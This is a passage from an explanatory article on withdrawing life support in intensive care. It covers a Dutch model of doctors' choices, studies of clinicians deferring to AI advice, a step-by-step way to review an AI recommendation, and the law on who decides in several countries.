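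- share who would continue = e^C ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)
- share who would choose the trial = e^T ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)
- share who would withdraw = 1 ÷ (e^C + e^T + 1)

Here e is about 2.718, and the 1 is the term for withdrawal, which has a score of 0 (e^0 = 1). Software finds the weights by adjusting them until the model gives the highest possible probability to the 900 choices the doctors made.

The model fit well by the standards of the field, with a McFadden's ρ² of 0.25, where 0 is no better than a model with no information and 1 is perfect prediction. It still left much about the doctors' choices unexplained. The published figures imply that it gave the option a doctor actually chose an average probability of about 45% (a geometric mean), compared with 33% for random guessing.

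### One answer that reverses the result

A second invented patient illustrates the whole calculation. He is also 70 with a frailty score of 3–4, but his life expectancy before the illness was more than five years, and he is now suffering severely and not improving. His doctors expect slight limits from his heart (class II on the New York Heart Association scale), moderate lung damage, and a disability of 2–3 on the modified Rankin scale, so he should need some help at most and be able to walk unaided. Three other entries are at level 0: a couple more weeks in intensive care, adequate kidneys and no tube-feeding.

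| Entry | Level | Continue | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 7.280 | 3.550 |
| Age 70 | 2 | −3.700 | −1.942 |
| Frailty 3–4 | 1 | −1.080 | −0.320 |
| Life expectancy over 5 years | 2 | +0.974 | +0.682 |
| No improvement | 1 | +1.250 | +0.282 |
| Severe suffering | 1 | −1.140 | −0.391 |
| Heart, class II | 1 | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Moderate lung damage | 1 | −1.330 | −0.396 |
| Rankin 2–3 | 1 | −0.700 | −0.259 |
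| **Score if disability is possibly acceptable** | 0 | **0.705** | **0.988** |
| Disability most likely unacceptable | 1 | −3.280 | −1.940 |
| **Score if disability is most likely unacceptable** | | **−2.575** | **−0.952** |

("No improvement" raises the scores because the alternative on the form is deterioration.)

If the patient might accept the expected disability, the three terms are 2.02 for continuing, 2.69 for the trial and 1 for withdrawal. They add up to 5.71, so about 35% of doctors would continue, 47% would choose the trial and 18% would withdraw. If he would most likely find it unacceptable, the terms become 0.08, 0.39 and 1, and the shares are about 5%, 26% and 68%.

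His physical condition is the same, but withdrawal goes from the least popular option to the choice of a clear majority because of one answer, which usually comes from the family. In the model, that answer lowers the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by a factor of about 27 (95% confidence interval 11 to 65).

The form makes the patient's wishes look more certain than they often are. In the pilot, it could show that a patient would accept certain limitations but not others. The final form has only "possibly acceptable" and "most likely unacceptable". The first man's daughter says he would hate to depend on anyone, and someone has to decide whether that means he would rather die than need help with a shower. The form has no entry for a family that disagrees, and relatives are often wrong about what a patient wants.

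So the doctor should run the form twice, once with each answer. If the result reverses, as it does for both of these men, asking more colleagues won't help her much, and she needs better evidence of what the patient wanted.

### What counted, and for which doctors

Age had the most influence. Raising it from 40 to 85 lowers the score for continuing by 5.55, compared with 3.28 for the patient's values, 2.66 for severe lung damage, 2.55 for the worst heart failure and 2.16 for the highest frailty level on the form. Thoral and colleagues had expected frailty to matter more. They suggest that doctors may use frailty to decide whom to admit and age to decide how long to continue.

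The expected extra time in intensive care had no detectable effect, although doctors had asked for it on the form. Perhaps they ignore such forecasts because they know they are unreliable, or "a couple of months" may have meant little to them without a diagnosis. Expected neurological disability also had less effect than one might think. The paper's explanation is that doctors rely on the patient's values to judge whether such a disability would be acceptable.

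The study found no significant difference between the two hospitals (p = 0.37), but it did find one between specialists and fellows (p < 0.0001). The published weights for each group give these shares for the second patient, if the disability is possibly acceptable:

| Whose answers | Continue | Trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 doctors | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Amsterdam UMC | 46% | 38% | 17% |
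| OLVG | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| Specialists | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Fellows | 12% | 79% | 10% |

A similar share of doctors at each hospital would withdraw, but 46% at one would simply continue, compared with 20% at the other. With fewer than 20 doctors from each hospital, that gap may be due to chance. But a test on so few people could also miss a real difference, so the result doesn't show that doctors at the two hospitals think alike.

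Frailty was the only individual weight that still differed between specialists and fellows after correction for multiple comparisons. Fellows weighted it more than four times as heavily when choosing between continuing and withdrawing. The fellows' weights come from ten people, and I would not expect a larger group to give closely matching values.

### What the percentage does not mean

A 47% share for the trial doesn't mean the trial has a 47% chance of working. The invented patients had no outcomes, so nobody could learn from them which choice works better.

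The doctor also enters her own forecast of the patient's heart, lung and brain damage into the form. If she enters severe instead of moderate lung damage for the second patient, the share of doctors who would continue drops from 35% to 16%, and the share who would withdraw rises from 18% to 30%. Her colleagues never checked that forecast, so if she is too pessimistic, the result will reflect her mistake but look like their agreement.

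A majority view among doctors also doesn't show what is right. Ten Broeke and colleagues distinguish what experts "would" do, which their method estimates, from what they "should" do, which is a matter for guidelines. They warn that if the experts in the experiment share a misjudgment, the tool could carry it into real decisions. Doctors' shared pessimism can be wrong about survival. *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) cites an American study in which doctors thought 123 of 1,136 intensive care patients were receiving futile treatment. Six months later, 85% of the 123 had died, but about 18 were alive. All the survivors were in severely compromised health, so the doctors may still have been right that treatment brought too little benefit.

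Most doctors may also choose differently from most of the public. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the general population chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses, and recommend testing their model with the public and patient groups.

The figure is incomplete even as a description of colleagues, because the model uses one set of weights for everyone and can't distinguish a group split into two firm camps from a group in which each doctor is unsure. The doctor would want to know which it is, since two camps probably disagree about values, while general uncertainty is a reason to wait and look again.

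The authors list further limits. The cases were invented and named no disease, and each showed a single moment, whereas real teams reassess patients daily. The form leaves out staffing, pressure on beds, religion, earlier family meetings and doctors' experience of lawsuits. All participants worked at one of two urban Dutch hospitals, under Dutch law.

The model also assumes that each step up a scale has the same effect, so going from age 40 to 55 counts as much as going from 70 to 85. Thoral and colleagues tested this in their supplement and found that it didn't hold for age, earlier life expectancy, lung damage or kidney damage. They kept the simpler version because it is easier to read. Three of those four entries affect the second patient's score, so a difference of a few percentage points on the screen means little.

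### Shares, advice and the pressure to agree

Thoral and colleagues concede that their system may reinforce majority opinion. A doctor who would continue treatment might defer to the majority on learning that only 9% of her colleagues agree with her. They write that there are no large studies of peer pressure in end-of-life decisions, though one study of doctors' networks suggests at least a modest effect. They reply that the system partly reduces the problem by showing the share of doctors who favor each option without recommending one.

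The reply is partly convincing, since a doctor who sees 47% for a trial and 35% for continuing can tell that her colleagues disagree, which she couldn't tell from a recommendation alone. It is less convincing when a large majority favours one option. The screen also colours entries green if they favour continuing and red if they favour withdrawal, and many people will read those colours as good and bad.

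The related model for newborns shows how hard it is to separate the share of experts who would operate from advice on whether to operate. To compare the model with past decisions, Verhoeven and colleagues had to turn each percentage into advice for surgery or comfort care. For the national version, a cut-off of 89% matched those decisions best. The model estimated that 87.8% of experts would operate on one baby, which was below the cut-off, so the researchers counted it as advice for comfort care. Most doctors shown that figure would surely take it as strong support for surgery.

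Some indirect evidence comes from a study of drug and fluid doses, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients on paper. Seeing colleagues' doses did not significantly change their prescriptions, but seeing an AI system's suggestion did. The Amsterdam screen presents colleagues' opinions through an AI system, so doctors might respond to it in either way. A doctor can also correct a dose an hour later, and may respond differently to others' opinions when the patient will die.

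Updating the model could increase the pressure on doctors to follow the majority. Ten Broeke and colleagues propose adding each new real-life choice to the system. If doctors saw the majority view before making those choices, some would follow it, and the next version would show a larger majority even though no one had new evidence.

### Earlier systems and the missing bedside test

The method began with newborns, when ten Broeke and colleagues asked 15 specialists to judge 35 invented cases of babies with necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature infants, and to recommend surgery or comfort care. The model's estimate differed from the actual split by an average of 4.5 percentage points. *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis* (van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues, 2023) extended the experiment to the whole of the Netherlands, where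 62 of 109 invited experts took part. The expected outlook from a brain ultrasound influenced the recommendations most. Surgeons recommended an operation in 62% of their answers and neonatologists in 57%. Among the four largest hospital groups, the rate ranged from 53% to 63%.

*Behavioural artificial intelligence technology for COVID-19 intensivist triage decisions* (de Metz, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to intensive care admission during the pandemic. Forty doctors from the same two Amsterdam hospitals made 1,000 decisions about invented COVID-19 patients. The main factors in their decisions were frailty, age, existing cognitive problems, the patient's own view and whether the unit had room. The authors planned to check the model against past and new patients next.

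Nobody appears to have published a bedside test of any of these systems. The closest is Verhoeven and colleagues' comparison with 40 real decisions about newborns, in which the version built on local experts matched 34 and the national version matched 32. Those figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same 40 babies and the doctors who filled in the forms could already have known how each child had fared. Parents' wishes also seemed to influence the real decisions more than the model allowed for. The researchers plan a prospective study at several Dutch centres.

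Independent testing matters because the developers have a commercial interest in the system. According to the declaration in Thoral (2026), one author owns Councyl, the Delft company that developed the technology, another co-founded it and two work there. The newborn and COVID-19 papers also have authors with ties to the company. But the Amsterdam researchers have published their data, code and weights, so outsiders can check the calculations. A bedside test would have to go further by comparing decisions made with and without the screen and recording how often doctors changed their minds after seeing the shares, and in which direction.

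## Reviewing the recommendation without being led by it

Suppose a language model has processed a patient's notes and recommends turning off his ventilator. His doctor can reject the advice, but in experiments on diagnosis, many doctors go along with a wrong suggestion even when the evidence against it is in front of them. Researchers have barely studied whether this also happens in decisions about life support, so a method for reviewing such advice has to rest partly on experiments in reading mammograms and diagnosing breathless patients, and partly on reasoning.

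### What wrong advice does to a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study didn't measure how accurately the radiologists grade without one. Part of the gap is probably due to correct suggestions improving their accuracy.

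Radiologists may look less carefully when the AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. In those cases, they also fixed their eyes on the images less often and for less time.

In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested how bad AI advice compares with no advice. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*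 (2023) reports that accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' unaided level with an ordinary model and its explanations, but fell 11.3 points below that level when the model was systematically biased.

If clinicians gain 4.4 points from good advice and lose 11.3 from biased advice, they do better on average with the advice than without it as long as less than roughly 28% of it is biased (4.4 ÷ 15.7). This calculation counts every mistake equally. If a mistake caused by biased advice does ten times the harm of one prevented by good advice, the limit falls below 4%. Turning off the ventilator of someone who would have recovered may well be that much worse than an unnecessary week of treatment, though nobody has measured the ratio.

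Errors in a language model's fluent advice can also mislead doctors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. The doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points in each.

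Participants in the trial could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it can be, because wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

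### When doctors keep their own view

Doctors in two busy Chinese hospitals seem to have behaved quite differently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. About two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which took their history and sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the other patients, the report gave only age and sex.

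The researchers then checked whether a classifier could identify from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57 (1 would be perfect) and a P value of 0.81. The notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. If doctors had been pasting in the chatbot's assessments, the notes should have differed, so the trial is good evidence against wholesale copying.

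It is much weaker evidence about wrong advice. Suppose the report was wrong for 5% of patients and doctors followed half of those errors. Only 2.5% of the diagnoses would change, and a comparison of whole groups of notes would probably miss that. Tao and colleagues also compared individual reports with the matching notes. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and openly disagreed in very few, while the remaining notes were blank. That pattern could appear whether doctors reached the same correct diagnosis independently or deferred to the report.

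Doctors can also ignore advice they should have taken. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

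Rejecting AI on principle can therefore harm patients. Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. If the doctor treating the man on the ventilator privately gives him a 5% chance and a sound model estimates 35%, ignoring the model might lead to his death.

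These results conflict largely because the studies had different designs. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the recommendations and scored the doctors' answers, so they measured what happens when advice is wrong. Tao and colleagues left the chatbot's errors as they occurred, and probably measured mostly the effect of good advice.

The doctors also had different information. The specialists in the Chinese trial could question their patients in person, while a doctor given a written case has only the text and the AI's opinion of it. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, so they can't have relied on it much. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most of the randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks.

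The man's doctor has something in common with both groups. She can examine him as often as she likes, and she has days to decide. But she can't see his chance of recovery at the bedside, and she may depend on the screen for that as much as someone reading a written case does.

### Explanations, training, seniority and time

Explanations didn't protect clinicians from the biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, although one might expect a doctor who can see the model's reasons to notice when they are bad. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a map of the image areas that had influenced the model brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

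Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI, a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not significantly improve scores.

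The paper interprets its results as showing that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but its own figures give little support for that. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong answer in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the bare diagnosis and 80.0% with the ranked list. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), so radiologists who saw the reasoning started with better advice. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained significant after one statistical adjustment for this, but not when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

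An explanation is still useful for checking facts. If the language model's reasons for withdrawal include kidney failure, the doctor knows that it has misread the notes, because the man's kidneys work. The colours that Thoral and colleagues put on the Amsterdam form can also help her find a mistaken entry. But an explanation won't include information the model never received, and a well-written explanation doesn't make the recommendation more likely to be right.

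Training did not prevent the errors in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Since all had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

A prompt at the moment of decision may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked on six cases. In three of the cases, ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, calculated from the scores of three other types of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case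 ratings together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Relying on the same light for the man would be risky because the three models may have learned from the same medical literature, including studies in which doctors withdrew treatment and patients then died. If so, the models could agree on a prognosis that is too pessimistic, and the light would still be green.

Seniority gives some protection against wrong AI estimates. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Junior residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For senior residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

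This looks inconsistent with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that even very experienced radiologists did much worse after wrong suggestions. The tasks may explain the difference. The residents read a written description of each scan, and the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, so anyone who understood the description could see that something was wrong. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, which makes a wrong suggestion easier to believe.

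Doctors learn most from experience when they find out that they were wrong. A radiologist can check her reading against the biopsy. An intensive care doctor rarely finds out that withdrawing life support was a mistake, so 20 years of practice could make her more confident without making her more accurate. This is a reason for caution when a senior doctor agrees with a model's pessimistic prediction, though nobody seems to have tested the argument.

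The evidence for giving doctors more time is weaker than one might expect. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. An extra hour will probably help the man's doctor if she uses it to find out something new, but rereading the same recommendation could make it more convincing to her.

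### Decisions without an answer key

No experiment published since 2024 appears to have tested whether AI advice biases decisions about resuscitation or withdrawing life support. Verhoeven and colleagues' comparison with past surgical cases can't show whether AI advice biases surgeons, because the surgeons had decided without seeing the model's output.

The closest experiment concerns advanced lung cancer. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American oncologists to estimate the life expectancy of three invented patients, and to say whether they would refer each patient to palliative care and discuss future treatment wishes. The oncologists then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

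At first, 54.9% of their estimates were accurate, meaning within a third of the figure from a published prognostic index that the researchers had updated. After the prediction, accuracy rose by 20.9 points on average. The form of the prediction made a large difference:

| What the prediction contained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy in months | +27.4 points |
| Months, plus a comparison with the doctor's other patients | +33.4 points |
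| The comparison only | +2.0 points (not significant) |

The algorithm's range of months was centred on the figure the researchers used as the right answer. The study therefore shows that oncologists moved towards a correct prediction. It included no wrong predictions, so it can't show whether they would have moved just as far towards one.

Their decisions hardly changed. Recommendations to discuss future wishes shifted by 1.3 points and palliative care referrals by 0.7. Doctors may change their forecast more easily than their treatment when they see a prediction, but the oncologists may also have had no reason to reconsider, because both steps are good practice early in advanced lung cancer whatever the exact prognosis. Withdrawing a ventilator depends much more on the forecast, so the same change in prognosis could have a larger effect there.

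Part of the decision about the man does have a right answer. If treatment continues, he will either be alive in six months or not, and the experiments with wrong diagnoses are reasonably good evidence of how a wrong forecast could mislead his doctor. The problem may be worse in his case. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people deferred to AI more when its advice was harder to verify. A radiologist can order a biopsy to check a diagnosis, but the man's doctor has no test that will show today whether he would recover.

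Whether he would have accepted the life that might follow is also a question of fact, although nobody can now check the answer. But whether that life is worth two more months of ventilation is a question of value, so nobody can measure how often doctors get it right.

Researchers could measure how far the advice influences doctors by giving many of them the same case and randomly assigning AI advice to continue or withdraw treatment. If 30% chose withdrawal after advice to continue and 50% after advice to withdraw, the advice would have changed 20 in every 100 decisions, even though the medical facts and the patient's wishes were identical. That wouldn't prove either choice wrong, but most families would surely object to a decision that depended on which advice the doctor was shown.

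An AI's recommendation may sway doctors less in decisions to withdraw treatment than in diagnosis, because several people usually discuss a withdrawal over several days and many doctors have firm convictions about it. But a tired doctor who dreads being responsible for a death may welcome a recommendation that seems to lessen that responsibility. Although no one has measured the size of the effect, a careful review takes a few hours at most and a mistaken withdrawal is permanent, so it makes sense to guard against the bias now.

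### The review, step by step

The procedure below combines the available evidence with reasoning about how advice misleads people. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the man's doctor does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge first | Writes down her forecast and what she would do | Parikh and colleagues used this order, but had no group that saw the prediction first |
| 2. Open the output | Compares it with what she wrote | Trials have tested the effect of AI advice in diagnosis, with mixed results |
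| 3. Name what would overturn it | Lists facts that would make the advice wrong | Reasoning; training against bias has had inconsistent results |
| 4. Examine him again | Checks those facts at the bedside | Reasoning, with indirect support from eye-tracking |
| 5. Ask a second senior doctor | Gets an opinion from someone who hasn't seen the output | Reasoning; a cardiac arrest trial uses something similar |
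| 6. Write down the reasons | Explains agreement as well as disagreement | Dratsch's suggestion that accountability helps |

In the first step she has to be specific, because a vague first opinion is easy to reinterpret once she has seen a clear one on the screen. She might write that he has a 20% to 40% chance of being alive in six months, that he would probably need some daily help, that she would try one more week of treatment, and that she isn't very sure. The software should hide the AI's output until she has saved her answers. If a colleague has already told her what the AI recommends, she should record that too, since her judgment is no longer independent.

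Liu and colleagues propose the same order for training in their DEFT-AI method, where trainees state their own reasoning before they look at the AI's. This doesn't make anyone immune to the AI's influence. All of the oncologists in Parikh and colleagues' experiment had committed to an estimate, and many still changed it. But the doctor does gain a record of how far she moved and in which direction.

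She also needs a rule for when to change her opinion, or she may keep her first one simply because she wrote it down. If a survival model has a good record with patients like him who stayed on treatment, its estimate is evidence, and she can reasonably move her own towards it. The language model has no such record. She should change her mind on its advice only if it points to something she can check, such as a laboratory result she had missed, because a recommendation to withdraw treatment is not in itself new information about the man.

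Third, the doctor asks what would have to be true for the recommendation to be wrong. Sedative still in the patient's blood might be making him look worse than he is. He might have an infection that a different antibiotic would clear. A nurse might have scored his frailty as it is now instead of as it was before the pneumonia. The statement that he would refuse to live with a disability might come only from his daughter. The doctor should write this list before she returns to the bedside, so that she checks for specific things instead of just confirming a general impression that he is doing badly.

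If the clinician finds an error in the data entered into the model, she corrects it and runs the model again. She should be just as willing to look for errors when she agrees with the output. Most people check advice they disagree with, but wrong advice that matches a doctor's own pessimism is the most likely to go unnoticed.

The second opinion catches more mistakes if it is independent. Suppose each of two doctors would wrongly favour withdrawal in one such case in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in one case in 25. If the second doctor has read the AI's recommendation and the first doctor's note, and repeats the first doctor's mistake half of the time, both will be wrong in one case in ten. Doctors share training and habits, so their mistakes are never completely unrelated, and even when they review the case separately, both will be wrong in more than one case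 in 25.

*Fever management with or without a temperature control device* sets out the protocol for *TEMP-CARE*, a trial of temperature control after cardiac arrest. In the trial, an outside physician assesses each unconscious patient's prognosis without knowing which treatment the patient received, and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. This arrangement is meant to keep the trial's results unbiased, but a hospital could also use it to check AI advice. The second doctor would examine the man, read his notes with the AI output removed, and write down a forecast before talking to the first doctor.

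The first doctor can also avoid revealing the answer she expects by asking "What do you think his chances are, and what would you do?" rather than "Do you agree that we should stop?" It helps if the second doctor is senior enough to disagree and doesn't work for the first. Once both have recorded their views, they can open the AI's output together so that any useful information in it isn't lost.

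In RSNA News' *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. Requiring written reasons is one way to make them feel accountable, although his experiment didn't test this. The hospital should ask doctors for reasons whether they accept or reject the advice. If they have to justify only a rejection, accepting becomes quicker, which could affect decisions late on a Friday. A good reason for agreeing, unlike "Consistent with AI recommendation", would make sense to someone who had never seen the AI's output. An example is that the patient's oxygen needs have risen for five days despite treatment of the infection.

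The two doctors may still disagree with each other or with the output. If the dispute is about his prognosis, a time-limited trial may settle it. If they agree on the prognosis but weigh it differently, another week of measurements won't resolve the disagreement, and they need to learn more about what he valued.

A doctor has to review an AI recommendation about code status while the patient is stable, because there is no time to review it properly once the heart stops. If she hasn't reviewed it by then, she is better off leaving it unopened and relying on what she and the team already know.

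### Keeping the skill to disagree

A doctor can judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation only if she can still make a good forecast without help. The main evidence that this ability fades with AI use comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. After their clinics began to use AI routinely, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof, because it comes from a single before-and-after study and something else, such as the mix of patients, could also have changed.

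Forecasting survival is a different skill from finding growths in a colonoscopy, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI erodes it. The loss would be harder to notice than in colonoscopy, where a clinic can count the growths its doctors find. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that if AI takes over routine cases, clinicians are left with only the hardest ones, and their expertise may fade quickly. They present this as an argument, not a measured effect.

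Junior doctors have a further problem, which Liu and colleagues call never-skilling. A trainee who sees the model's forecast every morning before examining any patients may never learn to make her own. In ten years, she could be a senior doctor who can't give colleagues an independent opinion.

The remedy is untested but would take little effort. Doctors could write down their own forecasts for many patients on ventilators, including those whose treatment nobody is thinking of stopping, and look up later what happened. The patients who stay on treatment are the most useful to learn from, because some will survive when their doctor predicted they wouldn't. They are also less ill than the man, so a good record with them wouldn't guarantee a good forecast for him. But his doctor would at least know whether she tends to be too pessimistic before she has to decide how much weight to give her own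 judgment against the AI's recommendation.

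## Establishing who decides and who prevails in a dispute

By now the man's doctor has her own forecast, a colleague's opinion and a view on the AI output. Whether she may act on them depends on the law where she works. In Ontario she would need someone's consent to turn off the ventilator. In the Netherlands, doctors may stop treatment they judge futile even if the family objects.

### Finding out who may decide

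The first question is whether the patient can decide for himself. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, doctors must assume that an adult has capacity unless the evidence makes it more likely than not that he lacks it. Before concluding that he lacks it, they must take all practicable steps to help him decide, and an unwise choice isn't proof of incapacity. The Act also adds two requirements to the general definition of capacity. The patient must be able to retain the relevant information, if only for a short time, and an inability to decide counts only if it comes from a problem with his mind or brain.

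A man on a ventilator can't talk, but he may be able to blink or point to letters. His doctor should therefore lighten his sedation if that is safe, and try more than once to communicate with him. Capacity also depends on the decision. He might be unable to weigh up two more months of ventilation but still able to show which of his children he trusts to speak for him. The Act also requires the doctor to consider whether he is likely to regain capacity, and when. If a model suggests that he could be awake in ten days, that is a good reason to wait and ask him.

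If the patient can't decide, the clinician looks for an advance directive. The British Medical Association's *Best interests toolkit* (2019) puts advance refusals of treatment ahead of powers of attorney. In England, an adult's advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors if the patient put it in writing, signed it in front of a witness who also signed, and stated that it applies even if their life is at risk. It no longer binds them if the patient later withdrew it, gave an attorney power over the same decision, or acted in a way that clearly contradicts it. It also doesn't apply in circumstances that the patient didn't foresee and that would have changed their decision.

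A prediction can affect whether the document applies. If the man had refused ventilation "if there is no hope of recovery", a 35% chance of survival would suggest that his refusal doesn't cover his present state. The doctor would have to check that figure as carefully as one used to justify withdrawal.

The law on who can act as a patient's surrogate varies by place. In England, an attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly allows it. Relatives without this authority have a right to be heard where consulting them is practicable and appropriate, but they can't consent or refuse on the patient's behalf. Many other places give that power to relatives in a fixed order. *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* (Marshall, Davis and Fogelman, 2025), an American guideline, calls for a standard process to identify and record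 the legal surrogate, preferably run by the hospital. Without one, a doctor who favours withdrawing life support could easily start treating a daughter as the family's spokesperson because the daughter agrees with her.

In England, if a patient has no suitable person to consult apart from paid carers, the NHS must instruct an independent mental capacity advocate before a serious treatment decision, unless the decision is too urgent to wait. The advocate can see the patient in private and copy relevant health records. Regulations can also let the advocate seek another medical opinion and challenge the decision, but the advocate doesn't make it. For such patients, Texas instead requires a second doctor to agree, who either isn't treating the patient or represents the ethics committee, and in Ontario a public official decides.

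A wrong prediction is especially dangerous for these patients, because no relative will question it. The hospital should give the advocate or second doctor the AI's output and the evidence on how often it is wrong.

### How much power the family has

The man left no directive and appointed nobody, so everything depends on what his children can insist on.

| Place | Whose agreement the doctor needs to withdraw | If the son and daughter disagree | Whether doctors can stop over the family's objection |
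|---|---|---|---|
| England | No relative's, but she must consult them | Discussion, mediation, then the Court of Protection | Not on their own; a judge decides |
| Texas | The surrogate's (spouse first, then adult children) | A court may have to appoint a guardian | Yes, after a committee review and time to look for another hospital |
| Ontario | The substitute decision-maker's | The Public Guardian and Trustee decides | Only if a review board rules against the family |
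| Netherlands | Nobody's, once doctors judge treatment futile | The doctor follows the professional standard of good care | Yes |
| South Korea | Close relatives', acting together | Treatment continues | No |

American surrogates have real authority, but its limits vary by state. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of a woman's wishes before her parents could stop her tube-feeding. Some states let a majority of the patient's adult children decide, but this rule can't settle a disagreement between two children.

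Ontario's rule comes from its Health Care Consent Act and *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013). Doctors in Toronto wanted to take a man off a ventilator, and his wife refused. The Supreme Court of Canada held that withdrawing life support counted as treatment under the Act, so the doctors needed her consent. A surrogate must follow any applicable wish the patient expressed while capable or, if there is none, act in the patient's best interests. A doctor who thinks the surrogate has not done this can take the case to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal. The court was interpreting a statute that applies only in Ontario, although Prince and colleagues describe this as the Canadian position.

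Under Dutch law, a patient's representative can refuse treatment on the patient's behalf but can't require doctors to continue treatment that no longer meets the standard of good care. Doctors should explain the decision to stop to the family and try to reach agreement, but they don't need their consent.

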